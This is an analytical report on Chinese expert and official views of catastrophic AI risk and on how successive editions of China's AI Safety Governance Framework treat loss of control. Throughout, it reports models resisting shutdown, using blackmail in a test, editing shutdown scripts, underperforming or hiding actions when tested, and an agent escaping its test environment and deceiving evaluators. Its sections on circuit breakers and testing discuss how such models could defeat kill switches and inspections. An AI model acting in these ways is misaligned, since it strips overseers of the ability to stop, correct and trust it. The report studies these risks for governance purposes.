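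Most prominent Chinese experts accept that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They disagree about whether the more urgent danger is AI itself or the people who use it, and about how much attention a catastrophe deserves if it seems unlikely to happen soon.

### Losing control for good

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the scientists most worried about runaway AI. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Both co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), an article in *Science*. They note that companies are trying to build general-purpose systems that act on their own and pursue goals, and warn that greater ability and autonomy could soon amplify AI's effects enormously. The dangers they list include an "irreversible loss of human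 control over autonomous AI systems".

Much of the argument depends on the word "irreversible". Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures and fixing them. If people permanently lost control of a system, they could not fix it afterward, so they would have to do the safety work before anyone had proof of the danger.

The *AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025)*, published in January 2026 by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, cites some early evidence from foreign tests in which models resisted being switched off. OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in seven of 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown in a fictional scenario, tried blackmail in up to 84% of runs. The testers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that models will sometimes attempt it, but not that they could succeed against a careful developer.

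Zeng Yi, who spoke of extinction at the UN Security Council, has more official standing than most scientists with this view. He was China's nominee to the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report by about 40 experts for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. According to AI Safety in China, the experts see risks to international security "and even human survival". They discuss cyberattacks, weapons misuse and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, or ability far beyond humans'.

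Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues point out that only a few countries take part in joint safety tests of frontier models. They want a system centred on the United Nations, with shared testing platforms and early warnings. If the system identified a catastrophic risk, emergency procedures could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. Governments would also try to agree on which "uncontrollable risks" threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict AI in sensitive areas of weapons technology.

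The proposal is much more specific than Xi's single mention of loss of control, and the CAC's role could bring it to regulators' attention. But the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. AI Safety in China concludes that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion of extreme risk there.

### Terrorists before runaway machines

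A second group of scholars focuses on people who would use AI to do harm. In February 2026, CISS discussed the problem in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organization. A month later, CISS published six essays as *Misuse of Artificial Intelligence by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security*.

Xiao Qian of CISS writes in one of them that a model can be dangerous without containing any secrets. It can gather scattered public information, put it in context and answer increasingly detailed questions, which shortens the training an attacker needs. Xiao cites a December 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, in which three models from 2024 gave researchers fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Xiao acknowledges that guidance is not a finished weapon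 and that evidence of real misuse is still at an early stage. According to Xiao, governments and experts broadly agree that AI-assisted attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons are improbable but would have extreme consequences, while cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term risks.

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, calls terrorists' use of language models so far "scattered" and "experimental". For example, after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, supporters of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the attack. Sun worries that attacks are getting cheaper while defence is getting more expensive. But the real incidents he cites mostly involve propaganda, radicalization and help with planning, so the argument for expecting mass casualties still depends on laboratory tests.

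Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that a group investigators can't trace may try things a state would avoid, because it has little reason to fear retaliation and its victims bear the damage. Lu proposes a binding convention, partly modelled on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models. Sun wants multilateral export controls on highly capable models, and checks by cloud companies on customers who train large ones. He borrows both ideas from American rules, although he thinks those rules mostly serve competition. This is notable for a Chinese scholar, given how strongly Beijing objects to American chip controls.

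Qi Haotian of Peking University is more wary of alarmism. Qi argues that the worst risks come from a combination of conditions, so an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only if laboratories are poorly supervised, materials can cross borders and people share practical know-how online. Qi would therefore rather strengthen regulators and technical safeguards than broadly restrict the spread of AI. This approach depends on the other barriers to misuse staying in place. The RAND test suggests that a model can explain practical steps that once took years to learn. If so, the need for practical know-how is already becoming a weaker barrier.

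"Misuse" can also cover more than weapons. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the CISS glossary's entry on loss of control, includes companies, universities and NGOs among non-state actors, along with terrorists. The threats he lists include separatism, interference in government decisions, hate speech and violations of privacy. So, as with *anquan*, an official who promises to prevent misuse may also mean ordinary content control.

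China and the United States could cooperate more easily on misuse than on other AI risks. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral student at CISS, notes that both countries fear terrorist attacks using AI, that ideology matters less on this issue than in most disputes, and that neither country would have to limit the other's AI development. But a plan aimed at terrorists would do little to prevent a disaster that a model causes without their involvement. Only some measures, such as testing models before release, would help with both risks.

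Some of this concern has reached official documents. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 called the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and weapons uses "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues mentioned no AI-driven risks. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may simply have wanted to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned about biology too, because people can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding means of verification.

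### Cooperation, and the trouble with the nuclear comparison

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, is best known for his work on AI governance. He also co-wrote the *Science* article with Yao and Zhang, so his interest in institutions doesn't mean he thinks loss of control is far-fetched.

Xiao Qian, too, wants safety work to proceed without waiting for the great powers to trust each other. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that official talks begin with misuse, where early agreement is most likely. A joint technical group could then take up malfunctions. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety researchers understand the most advanced systems best, but only governments can make policy and manage a national crisis. Xiao would begin to close it with named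 emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and regular channels between officials and technical experts.

Xiao illustrates the need with a recent accident. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent. The failure of control was reversible, and people from both countries had an interest in fixing it. Xiao also criticizes Washington for asking for cooperation while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for not publicly saying what it wants from the talks, which leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda.

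Scholars disagree about whether nuclear arms control is a useful model for governing AI. In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that the comparison involves two mistakes. One is to group AI and nuclear technology as "disruptive" and ignore how differently they work and affect the world. The other is to treat US-China competition as a new Cold War, which leaves out everyone else.

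Zheng accepts part of this criticism. Nuclear materials are scarce and states can guard them, while AI models are commercial products that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Zheng still calls for a form of AI "non-proliferation" aimed at the most dangerous uses. China and the United States would agree on red lines and then persuade other countries to adopt them. Starting with these two countries makes sense for the most advanced models, but less so for models already public, since a group that wants to misuse one can download it almost anywhere.

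### Should an unlikely catastrophe wait?

CAICT makes the most explicit statement that addressing loss of control can wait. Its report of 24 November 2025, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* calls the "AI Safety/Security Research Report", covers the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

CAICT proposes ranking risks by how severe and how likely the harm is, and by how mature the technology behind it is. The table is based on the account in AI Safety in China.

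| Priority | Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already visible in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term and based on immature technology | AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control |
| Low | Limited in scope, or without a threat to physical space so far | New applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

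CAICT recommends monitoring the danger over the long term and preparing for it technically, and its "frontier risks" include models that resist alignment. Its evidence on self-awareness is weak. It cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, but computers routinely communicate that way. In line with its priorities, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models for faulty code and help with cyberattacks. It did not discuss CBRN weapons, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

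The ranking is defensible. CAICT advises companies that have to deal with current failures. In its own tests, language models gave false information in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30%. A safety team that spent most of its budget on AI that does not yet exist could neglect people whom AI is already harming. CAICT can also raise the priority of a risk as the technology advances.

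The difficulty is in combining the three factors. For illustration, suppose a data leak has a 90% chance of happening and would do one unit of damage, while loss of control has a one-in-1,000 chance and would do a million units. The expected damage is 0.9 units from the leak and 1,000 from loss of control, so low probability alone doesn't justify a low rank. If CAICT scores severity only in broad steps, a catastrophe may score only slightly higher than a serious accident. CAICT may also be counting the immaturity of the technology twice, because it is a large part of why loss of control seems unlikely soon.

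If the imagined damage can grow without limit, multiplying probability by damage will rank a far-fetched extinction scenario above every real harm. The better reply to CAICT is that ranking risks by near-term likelihood depends on having a clear warning and enough time afterwards to prepare. CAICT's own January report gives reasons to doubt this. In it, CAICT says that nobody can predict in theory which abilities will emerge as models grow, or precisely control their limits in training. CAICT also describes the chance of some events, including the use of AI in biochemical weapons, as hard to calculate, though its method needs an estimate of likelihood.

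A company that underestimates data leaks can pay compensation and tighten its systems, but one that underestimates loss of control may be unable to correct the mistake. CAICT's ranking could therefore reasonably guide how companies spend money on today's products, but it is a poor guide to when research on control should begin. The Hugging Face incident, which came after the ranking was published, also weakens the claim that loss of control is unlikely in the near term, at least for less extreme cases.

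In *From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025), Weng Chunlu starts instead from the disaster and asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, applies "bottom-line thinking", a Party phrase for planning around the worst case, and calls for safety thresholds and fault-tolerant backup systems. This kind of planning would not have to wait until a disaster became more likely, though Weng was not replying to CAICT, whose report came out later. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has similar fears and wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend extremely dangerous AI work.

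Leaders of Chinese AI companies have also begun to discuss AGI. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently spoken about it in public, emphasizing long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao sees this as a sign of a consensus like the one among Western laboratories, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for urgent action on AGI's risks. But Xiao quotes neither Liang nor Tang, and a developer who agreed with CAICT that loss of control was a distant problem could emphasize the same things. Xiao's summary is therefore not enough to show that either of them agrees with Zeng and Yao.

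### Fudan's case against calculating the risk

Some scholars think that estimating and ranking risks does not work for superintelligence. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, a Fudan University report for the July 2026 World AI Conference. They say most risk assessment assumes that AI improves continuously, that its dangers can be sorted into levels, and that it remains a tool. They expect superintelligence to break this continuity, and AI to become a new kind of actor.

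Yang and colleagues derive their term "spherical risk" from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who thought that people are shaped by the shared "spheres" they live in, from couples to nations. A person and a chatbot can also form a sphere. Yang and colleagues discuss an American who died by suicide about two months after becoming emotionally attached to Google's Gemini, and whose father sued the company. They think neither a technical fault nor the man's psychology is enough to explain his death. They argue that such a relationship can gradually change how a person thinks and feels, whereas people doing a standard risk assessment look for a separate event and estimate its probability and harm.

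The example doesn't prove that probabilities are useless. Doctors estimate the risks of addiction, which also develops gradually and affects judgment, and AI companies could similarly count cases of dangerous dependence. The argument is more convincing for a superintelligent system, because there are no past cases to count.

Yang and colleagues propose a continuing "contract" between humans and AI. A monitor would compare a model's prediction errors with those of a reference model and add up the differences. If the total passed a set limit, the system would pause and send the conflict to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's ruling would become a new rule for the system. An "ethicist AI" would oversee the contract and call the parties together to revise it.

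The monitor could miss harm that a model does in a familiar situation, because it relies on large prediction errors, which suggest that a situation is unfamiliar. The voting rule is stranger, since a human who rejects AI enhancement would have the same vote as a superintelligence. The rationale is that unequal votes would turn the contract into an order, which humans would be too weak to enforce. But a machine that could ignore an order could also ignore a vote, and the report concedes that every line of the contract would be open to reinterpretation.

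Its most practical idea is that regulators should ask how far a risk has progressed as well as how severe it is. Yang and colleagues take this from an ancient story about the physician Bian Que, who tells a duke that he has a mild illness just under the skin. The duke feels well and refuses treatment. Bian Que returns every ten days and finds that the disease has spread, until it reaches the marrow and he can do nothing. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, ethical guidance is enough at first, stricter measures follow, and legal intervention begins at the marrow stage. This doesn't fit the story, because treatment is useless by then. If loss of control is irreversible, legal powers would have to exist well before that stage.

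### How experts reach policy

The best-known meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists on extreme risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded them in October 2023. Meetings have followed in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The participants sign joint statements, which do not bind any government. In Venice in September 2024, they called for global cooperation against catastrophic AI risks, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines on what AI systems may do.

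The London meeting in April 2026 focused on attacks that people carry out with AI. Participants warned that non-state groups with limited technical skills could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026, *Preventing Large-Scale Harm to Society from AI-Driven Attacks*). So the scientists best known for fearing runaway AI also treat misuse as urgent. The topic may reflect what governments are ready to discuss as well as what the scientists fear most.

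It is hard to trace how much these statements affect policy. CAICT described the Venice and Shanghai statements in its January report, so at least one state institute follows the meetings. CISS has a more direct route to policymakers because it does research for several ministries, including foreign affairs, science and finance.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at the Paris summit, brings many of these people together. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry in the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, internationally connected Chinese experts wanted a body that could talk to those institutes and also suit China's political system. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and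 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, which spares the government from choosing one over its rivals. Members include Tsinghua, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, also has a role in AI standards. Singer and colleagues were more surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development among the members. It is a body under the industry ministry with little background in AI safety, and they suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

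The CnAISDA network mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, although several of its members run their own tests. It has no evident power to make a company delay a release or fix a model. Singer and colleagues thought the government supported the network mainly to gain a place in global discussions, but they also saw signs in a recent speech by Xi that the network's experts might be influencing the leadership. At the World AI Conference that July, CnAISDA hosted a side event on "technological progress and applications" of AI.

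CnAISDA lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang, Xue and Xiao all work. When the four appear together, concern about extreme risk can look more widespread among Chinese experts than it is. Zeng and the Fudan group share this concern, so it is not confined to Tsinghua. But CAICT, which belongs to the same network as Yao, gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

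## How has the AI Safety Governance Framework changed its account of extreme risk?

The committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework has to agree on one text even when Chinese experts disagree about loss of control, and it has published a new edition every September since 2024. The first edition described loss of control as a future possibility. By the third edition, in 2026, the Framework listed deception, hidden abilities and refusal of instructions among the faults of AI models.

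### How the three editions are built

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has released each edition during National Cybersecurity Week, a domestic awareness campaign, but different bodies have organized the drafting. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC coordinated the first release, and TC260 gathered input from across the AI community. CNCERT/CC, the national internet emergency centre, organized the work on the second edition. Xinhua reports that TC260 brought in the two CAC research bodies mentioned earlier, along with other institutes and companies, for the third.

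*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgments of the framework's second edition include Alibaba and Huawei as well as leading laboratories and universities. Companies therefore helped write advice meant for themselves, which should make it practical but also gave them a chance to keep it undemanding.

The drafters have kept the same basic structure in every edition. They begin with principles, sort risks into classes and match them with technical countermeasures, such as filtering training data. They then recommend governance measures, such as incident reporting and emergency plans, and add safety guidelines for people who build or use AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main structural changes in 2025: a third class of risk, a scale for grading risks, and guidelines arranged by stage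 of an AI system's life. The official English text has grown from 27 pages in the first edition to about 80 in the third.

| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Drafting organized by | TC260 | CNCERT/CC | TC260 |
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
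| Guidelines arranged by | Group (developers, providers, users) | Life-cycle stage | Life-cycle stage |
| Main additions | – | Risk grading, principles for trustworthy AI | Risk management for agents |
| Class that includes loss of control | Application, under "ethical risks" | Derivative | Derivative, with related model behaviour under inherent |

The official text of the first edition has only two risk classes. The drafters added the third, derivative risks, in 2025. Geopolitechs wrongly attributes all three to the first edition.

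### Losing control of AI

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covers runaway AI in one sentence, which is the last item in its list of risks, after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". The Framework says that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans", under a heading that places all of this "in the future".

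The sentence lists self-awareness alongside behaviour that engineers can test for. A tester can, for example, give a model access to a server and see whether it copies itself there. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a program could spread across thousands of computers without it. Including self-awareness makes the danger seem more remote, since a reader who doubts that machines can become conscious may dismiss the rest of the list too.

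In the second edition, the drafters kept the list and added a possible cause. The new passage, quoted in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), says it "cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what people expect. Such a leap could deprive regulators of the warning that CAICT's case for waiting depends on. But the passage was still about the future, and it appeared among the derivative risks, alongside unemployment, heavy use of electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

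The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build one that is better still. The preface leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control, and it asks only for attention and vigilance.

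The bigger change is a new entry in the list of inherent risks, on model behaviour that "deviates from expectations". The framework says that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. Acquiring outside resources was the first step in the 2024 scenario. Two years later it appears in a list of technical flaws, a few lines below hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts.

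A box beside the entry describes three kinds of incident that the industry has reported:

- Some models, told to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and went on with their task.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test, and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

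The drafters name no model or company. The shutdown example resembles the tests of OpenAI's o3 that CAICT had cited in January. The third example probably refers to the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Qingzhou Radio and Television's *When AI "Crosses the Line", How Can Countries Hold the Boundary Together?* (2026), the agent escaped its isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. A UN scientific panel reviewed the incident in its first thematic brief on 21 September, a week after TC260 published its text.

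Reports of this kind are better evidence than hypothetical scenarios, but they don't show that catastrophe is near. The box gives no figures for how often models behave this way, and attributes the first two kinds of behaviour to "individual" models. The escape into real systems is harder to discount, because the agent crossed a boundary that its developers had intended to contain it. Because the box names no developers, a Chinese developer could read it as a list of foreign companies' problems.

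Moving this behaviour into the class of inherent risks could still have practical effects. When loss of control was classed as an ethical or social risk, it was hard to say who should deal with it. A flaw in a model is its developer's responsibility, and developers already test for flaws such as hallucinations and try to reduce them. The framework also specifies that such behaviour puts in doubt whether people can control a system's operations, whether they can interrupt it, and whether safety tests are valid. Engineers can work on each of these problems more easily than on a risk as broad as "AI becoming uncontrollable".

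In introducing its three classes of risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework still gives AI's escape from human control as an example of a derivative risk. It therefore places early signs of loss of control among the faults of models and the extreme outcome among the effects on society. The framework also uses the word *shikong* (loss of control) in its broad everyday sense. In a passage on robots, vehicles and drones, the word refers to a single machine that goes wrong and sets off failures in the machines connected to it.

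### "Catastrophic risk" and the fifth principle

The principles in Framework 3.0 begin with a call for active study of "consensus guidelines" for responding to catastrophic AI risks. The first edition has no such phrase. Sheehan and Singer's account of the second edition discusses catastrophic risks, but in their own words, so the phrase may have first appeared in either the second edition (2025) or the third (2026).

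The commitment is modest. The drafters do not define catastrophic risk there, set a deadline or specify who should study it. In the same sentence, they call promoting AI innovation the "first priority". But the phrase gives officials and researchers an authoritative text to cite when they propose work on catastrophic risk, and the word "consensus" suggests that the drafters want other countries to take part.

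The list of harms that call for prompt action has also grown. In 2024 it covered threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By the third edition, it included risks to human "survival and development". That wording appears in a principle on being "inclusive and prudent", which also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under supervision and can make and correct mistakes. A sandbox would be a poor way to learn about an irreversible loss of control, and the principle does not explain how to tell whether the mistakes a new system might make could be corrected.

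The second edition added a fifth principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary quoted by Jiang that the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. In the third edition, the principle begins with a more immediate concern, agents whose behaviour escapes control, which the edition calls a "prominent" risk. It ends by repeating, almost word for word, Xi's July call for monitoring, emergency response and human control. The third edition also mentions the newly established World AI Cooperation Organization. The drafters evidently revised the text after the July conference or with advance knowledge of it.

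### Weapons knowledge

The AI Safety Governance Framework has described weapons misuse as a present danger from the beginning. In 2024, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The framework put this risk under "dual-use items and technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The same category included cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically.

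The second edition, as quoted by Jiang, explains how extremists or terrorists could use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which would undermine existing controls. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches outside documents while composing an answer. Sheehan and Singer consider this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably brings in dual-use knowledge.

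The countermeasure hardly changed. Both editions recommend that developers exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. This may help with rare and specialized material, such as detailed laboratory protocols. But the 2025 explanation shows that it can't be enough, because a model with a search tool can find documents that its developer left out of the training data. Much of the basic knowledge is also ordinary chemistry and biology, which a useful scientific model needs.

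The 2024 framework also recommended that providers remove features people might abuse and get better at tracing how customers end up using their systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both, at least in part, because it can read suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can no longer do either once someone has downloaded the model.

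### Cyberattacks without an attacker

The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework treated cyberattacks as something people do with AI. It said people could attack more easily by using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails.

Version 3.0 devotes a group of application risks to AI's effect on cybersecurity. It says attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and may even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. This could defeat defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks. Version 3.0 also warns that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of cyber power between countries, a concern close to the one State Security Minister Chen Yixin had expressed about American models the day before.

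The most unusual entry describes attacks that no person intended. An agent pursuing a legitimate goal breaks the rules, spontaneously forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack on its own. The framework says that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. It explains that agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and change files, so faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions if monitoring and isolation are weak. It adds that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

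This is very close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment. The user's goal is harmless and nobody tampers with the system, but the agent adopts a harmful way of reaching the goal. The AI Safety Governance Framework also says, in an entry on unreliable safeguards, that a model may fail to internalize safety rules if its "safety alignment" during training was inadequate. The specialists who discussed Xi's July speech could not tell whether he had misalignment in mind, but two months later the experts working under his internet regulator clearly did.

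### Models that anyone can download

The first edition encourages open-source AI to secure the supply chain. Its only related warning is that flaws in a foundation model could pass to applications built on it. Sheehan and Singer call the second edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The second edition warns that such models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" and that defects could spread widely as developers adapt the models. Its only countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying".

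The third edition describes the problem more exactly. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot update or repair every copy. The same entry also criticizes closed models, because one company designs their safeguards, outsiders find it hard to audit them and users cannot adjust them. The criticism is fair, though it also suits China, whose leading companies release many open models. In an emergency, the weaknesses of open models are more serious, because the owner of a closed model can withdraw it.

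Both the first and third editions also list among the inherent risks the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. The category of inherent *anquan* (safety or security) risks therefore now covers both foreign policy and models that deceive their testers.

### Could anyone check the countermeasures?

The Framework is meant to pair risks with remedies, so its value depends on the remedies. A useful remedy would let an outsider check whether a company had adopted it and whether it worked. The table applies this test to measures from the first two editions.

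| Risk | Countermeasure | Edition | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | 1.0 | Partly. A plan either exists or doesn't, but the drafters set no standard for it |
| AI escapes human control | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | 2.0 | Yes, by trying to stop the system |
| Models spread weapons knowledge | Exclude sensitive training data | 1.0, 2.0 | Only with an agreed list of what is sensitive |
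| Customers use AI to make weapons | Trace the end use of AI systems | 1.0 | For hosted services, but not for downloaded models |
| People use AI for cyberattacks | Protect running models from interference and tampering | 1.0 | Yes, but the measure addresses a different risk |
| Flaws spread from open models | "Strengthen" assessment | 2.0 | No, because there is no pass mark |

The mismatch over cyberattacks comes from a chart at the end of the first edition that pairs each risk with numbered measures. Protecting a model from intruders does not stop a paying customer from using it to write malicious code. The chart also has an odd gap, listing the exclusion of weapons data as a remedy for improper training content and data leaks but not for the weapons risk itself.

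Emergency controls are the only technical measure the chart lists for runaway AI. They apply to AI used in government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that affect public safety and health. The list does not include laboratories training powerful new models, where an AI that copied itself or sought resources might well appear first.

The first edition makes more useful proposals in its other sections. It says developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a commercial product, and service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. It also proposes that the state register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, whereas today's registration system applies to public services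 that can sway opinion. The first edition gives no figure for the threshold, so nobody can say which models would qualify.

The circuit breakers that the second edition proposes for "extreme situations" are much more concrete. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current becomes dangerous. The AI equivalent would stop a system when it crossed some limit, while one-click control would let a person stop it directly. Inspectors could test the one-click control by starting a task and checking whether pressing the button stops it.

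The incidents described in the third edition make this test less reassuring. A model that can edit its own shutdown script can disable the switch, so the switch has to run on equipment or software that the model cannot alter. A model that detects an inspection may also stop when instructed during the inspection but behave differently in ordinary use. Inspectors would need to examine how the switch is built as well as whether it works in a demonstration. They would also have to ask about other copies of the model, since stopping one does not stop copies already running elsewhere.

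Officials who explained the third edition on television mostly emphasized testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state broadcaster CCTV that companies' own assessments would be combined with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, and that the tests would change as the technology did. This makes it harder for a company to hide bad results, but it is less effective against a model that hides its abilities, because all three groups of testers could see the same misleading performance.

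Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components (hidden weaknesses that let an attacker take control) and for the strength of models' safety guardrails. These are fairly ordinary security problems with known test methods. If China does not yet test for them regularly, reliable tests for deception or autonomous replication are probably further away.

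### The principles for trustworthy AI

The second edition introduced an appendix of "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", and the third keeps it. Human control comes first among them. In the version Sheehan and Singer quote, people should set up a human control system at "critical stages" of AI systems so that humans keep final decision-making authority. Jiang also mentions value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values.

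Giving a person final authority on paper doesn't ensure that they can use it. Someone who approves one medical diagnosis at a time can exercise judgment, but an agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour, and a person asked to approve them all will soon stop reading. The principle would be stronger if the framework specified which stages are critical and how much time and information the person must have.

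Value alignment is ambiguous in the same way as *anquan*. Version 3.0's entry on safeguards connects alignment with a model's failure to absorb safety rules. Its entry on training data says that false or biased content can affect a model's alignment with values and lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content that the authorities ban. A company could therefore claim progress on alignment by improving its censorship, without making its model easier to stop.

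Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, sees the appendix and the fifth principle as a turning point. In a commentary for the CAC's website, reported by Jiang, Wang wrote that the Framework's main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang also thought the new section on derivative risks added humanity's long-term survival to familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation" (attempts to shape what people believe).

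Wang is right about greater prominence, but "leap" overstates the change in content. The first edition already included the risk of AI seizing control, and its guidelines already told users in key sectors to keep AI under human control. In the second edition, the drafters turned that advice into a principle for everyone. A commentary on the regulator's own website was also unlikely to play down the changes. Hong made a narrower claim, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, that the second edition brought AI's existential risks "into policy considerations". This is easier to defend, because officials who use the Framework now find those risks addressed in its governing principles.

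### From the Framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer considered whether the drafters were writing mainly for foreign governments, and concluded that the second edition was mostly for a domestic audience. The CAC released it at Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where it could more easily have impressed diplomats. Chinese agencies had also used the first edition to plan domestic standards. Foreign governments might still suspect that the passages on extreme risk were written mainly for them, because TC260 publishes an official English translation with each edition and presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

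In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to put it into practice. Standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect later that year. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard on classifying and grading risks. Geopolitechs sees the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding rules, and compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second edition's 30 or more pieces of advice on developing, deploying, operating and using AI fit that description better than its instruction to "strengthen" the assessment of open models, which includes no method for doing so.

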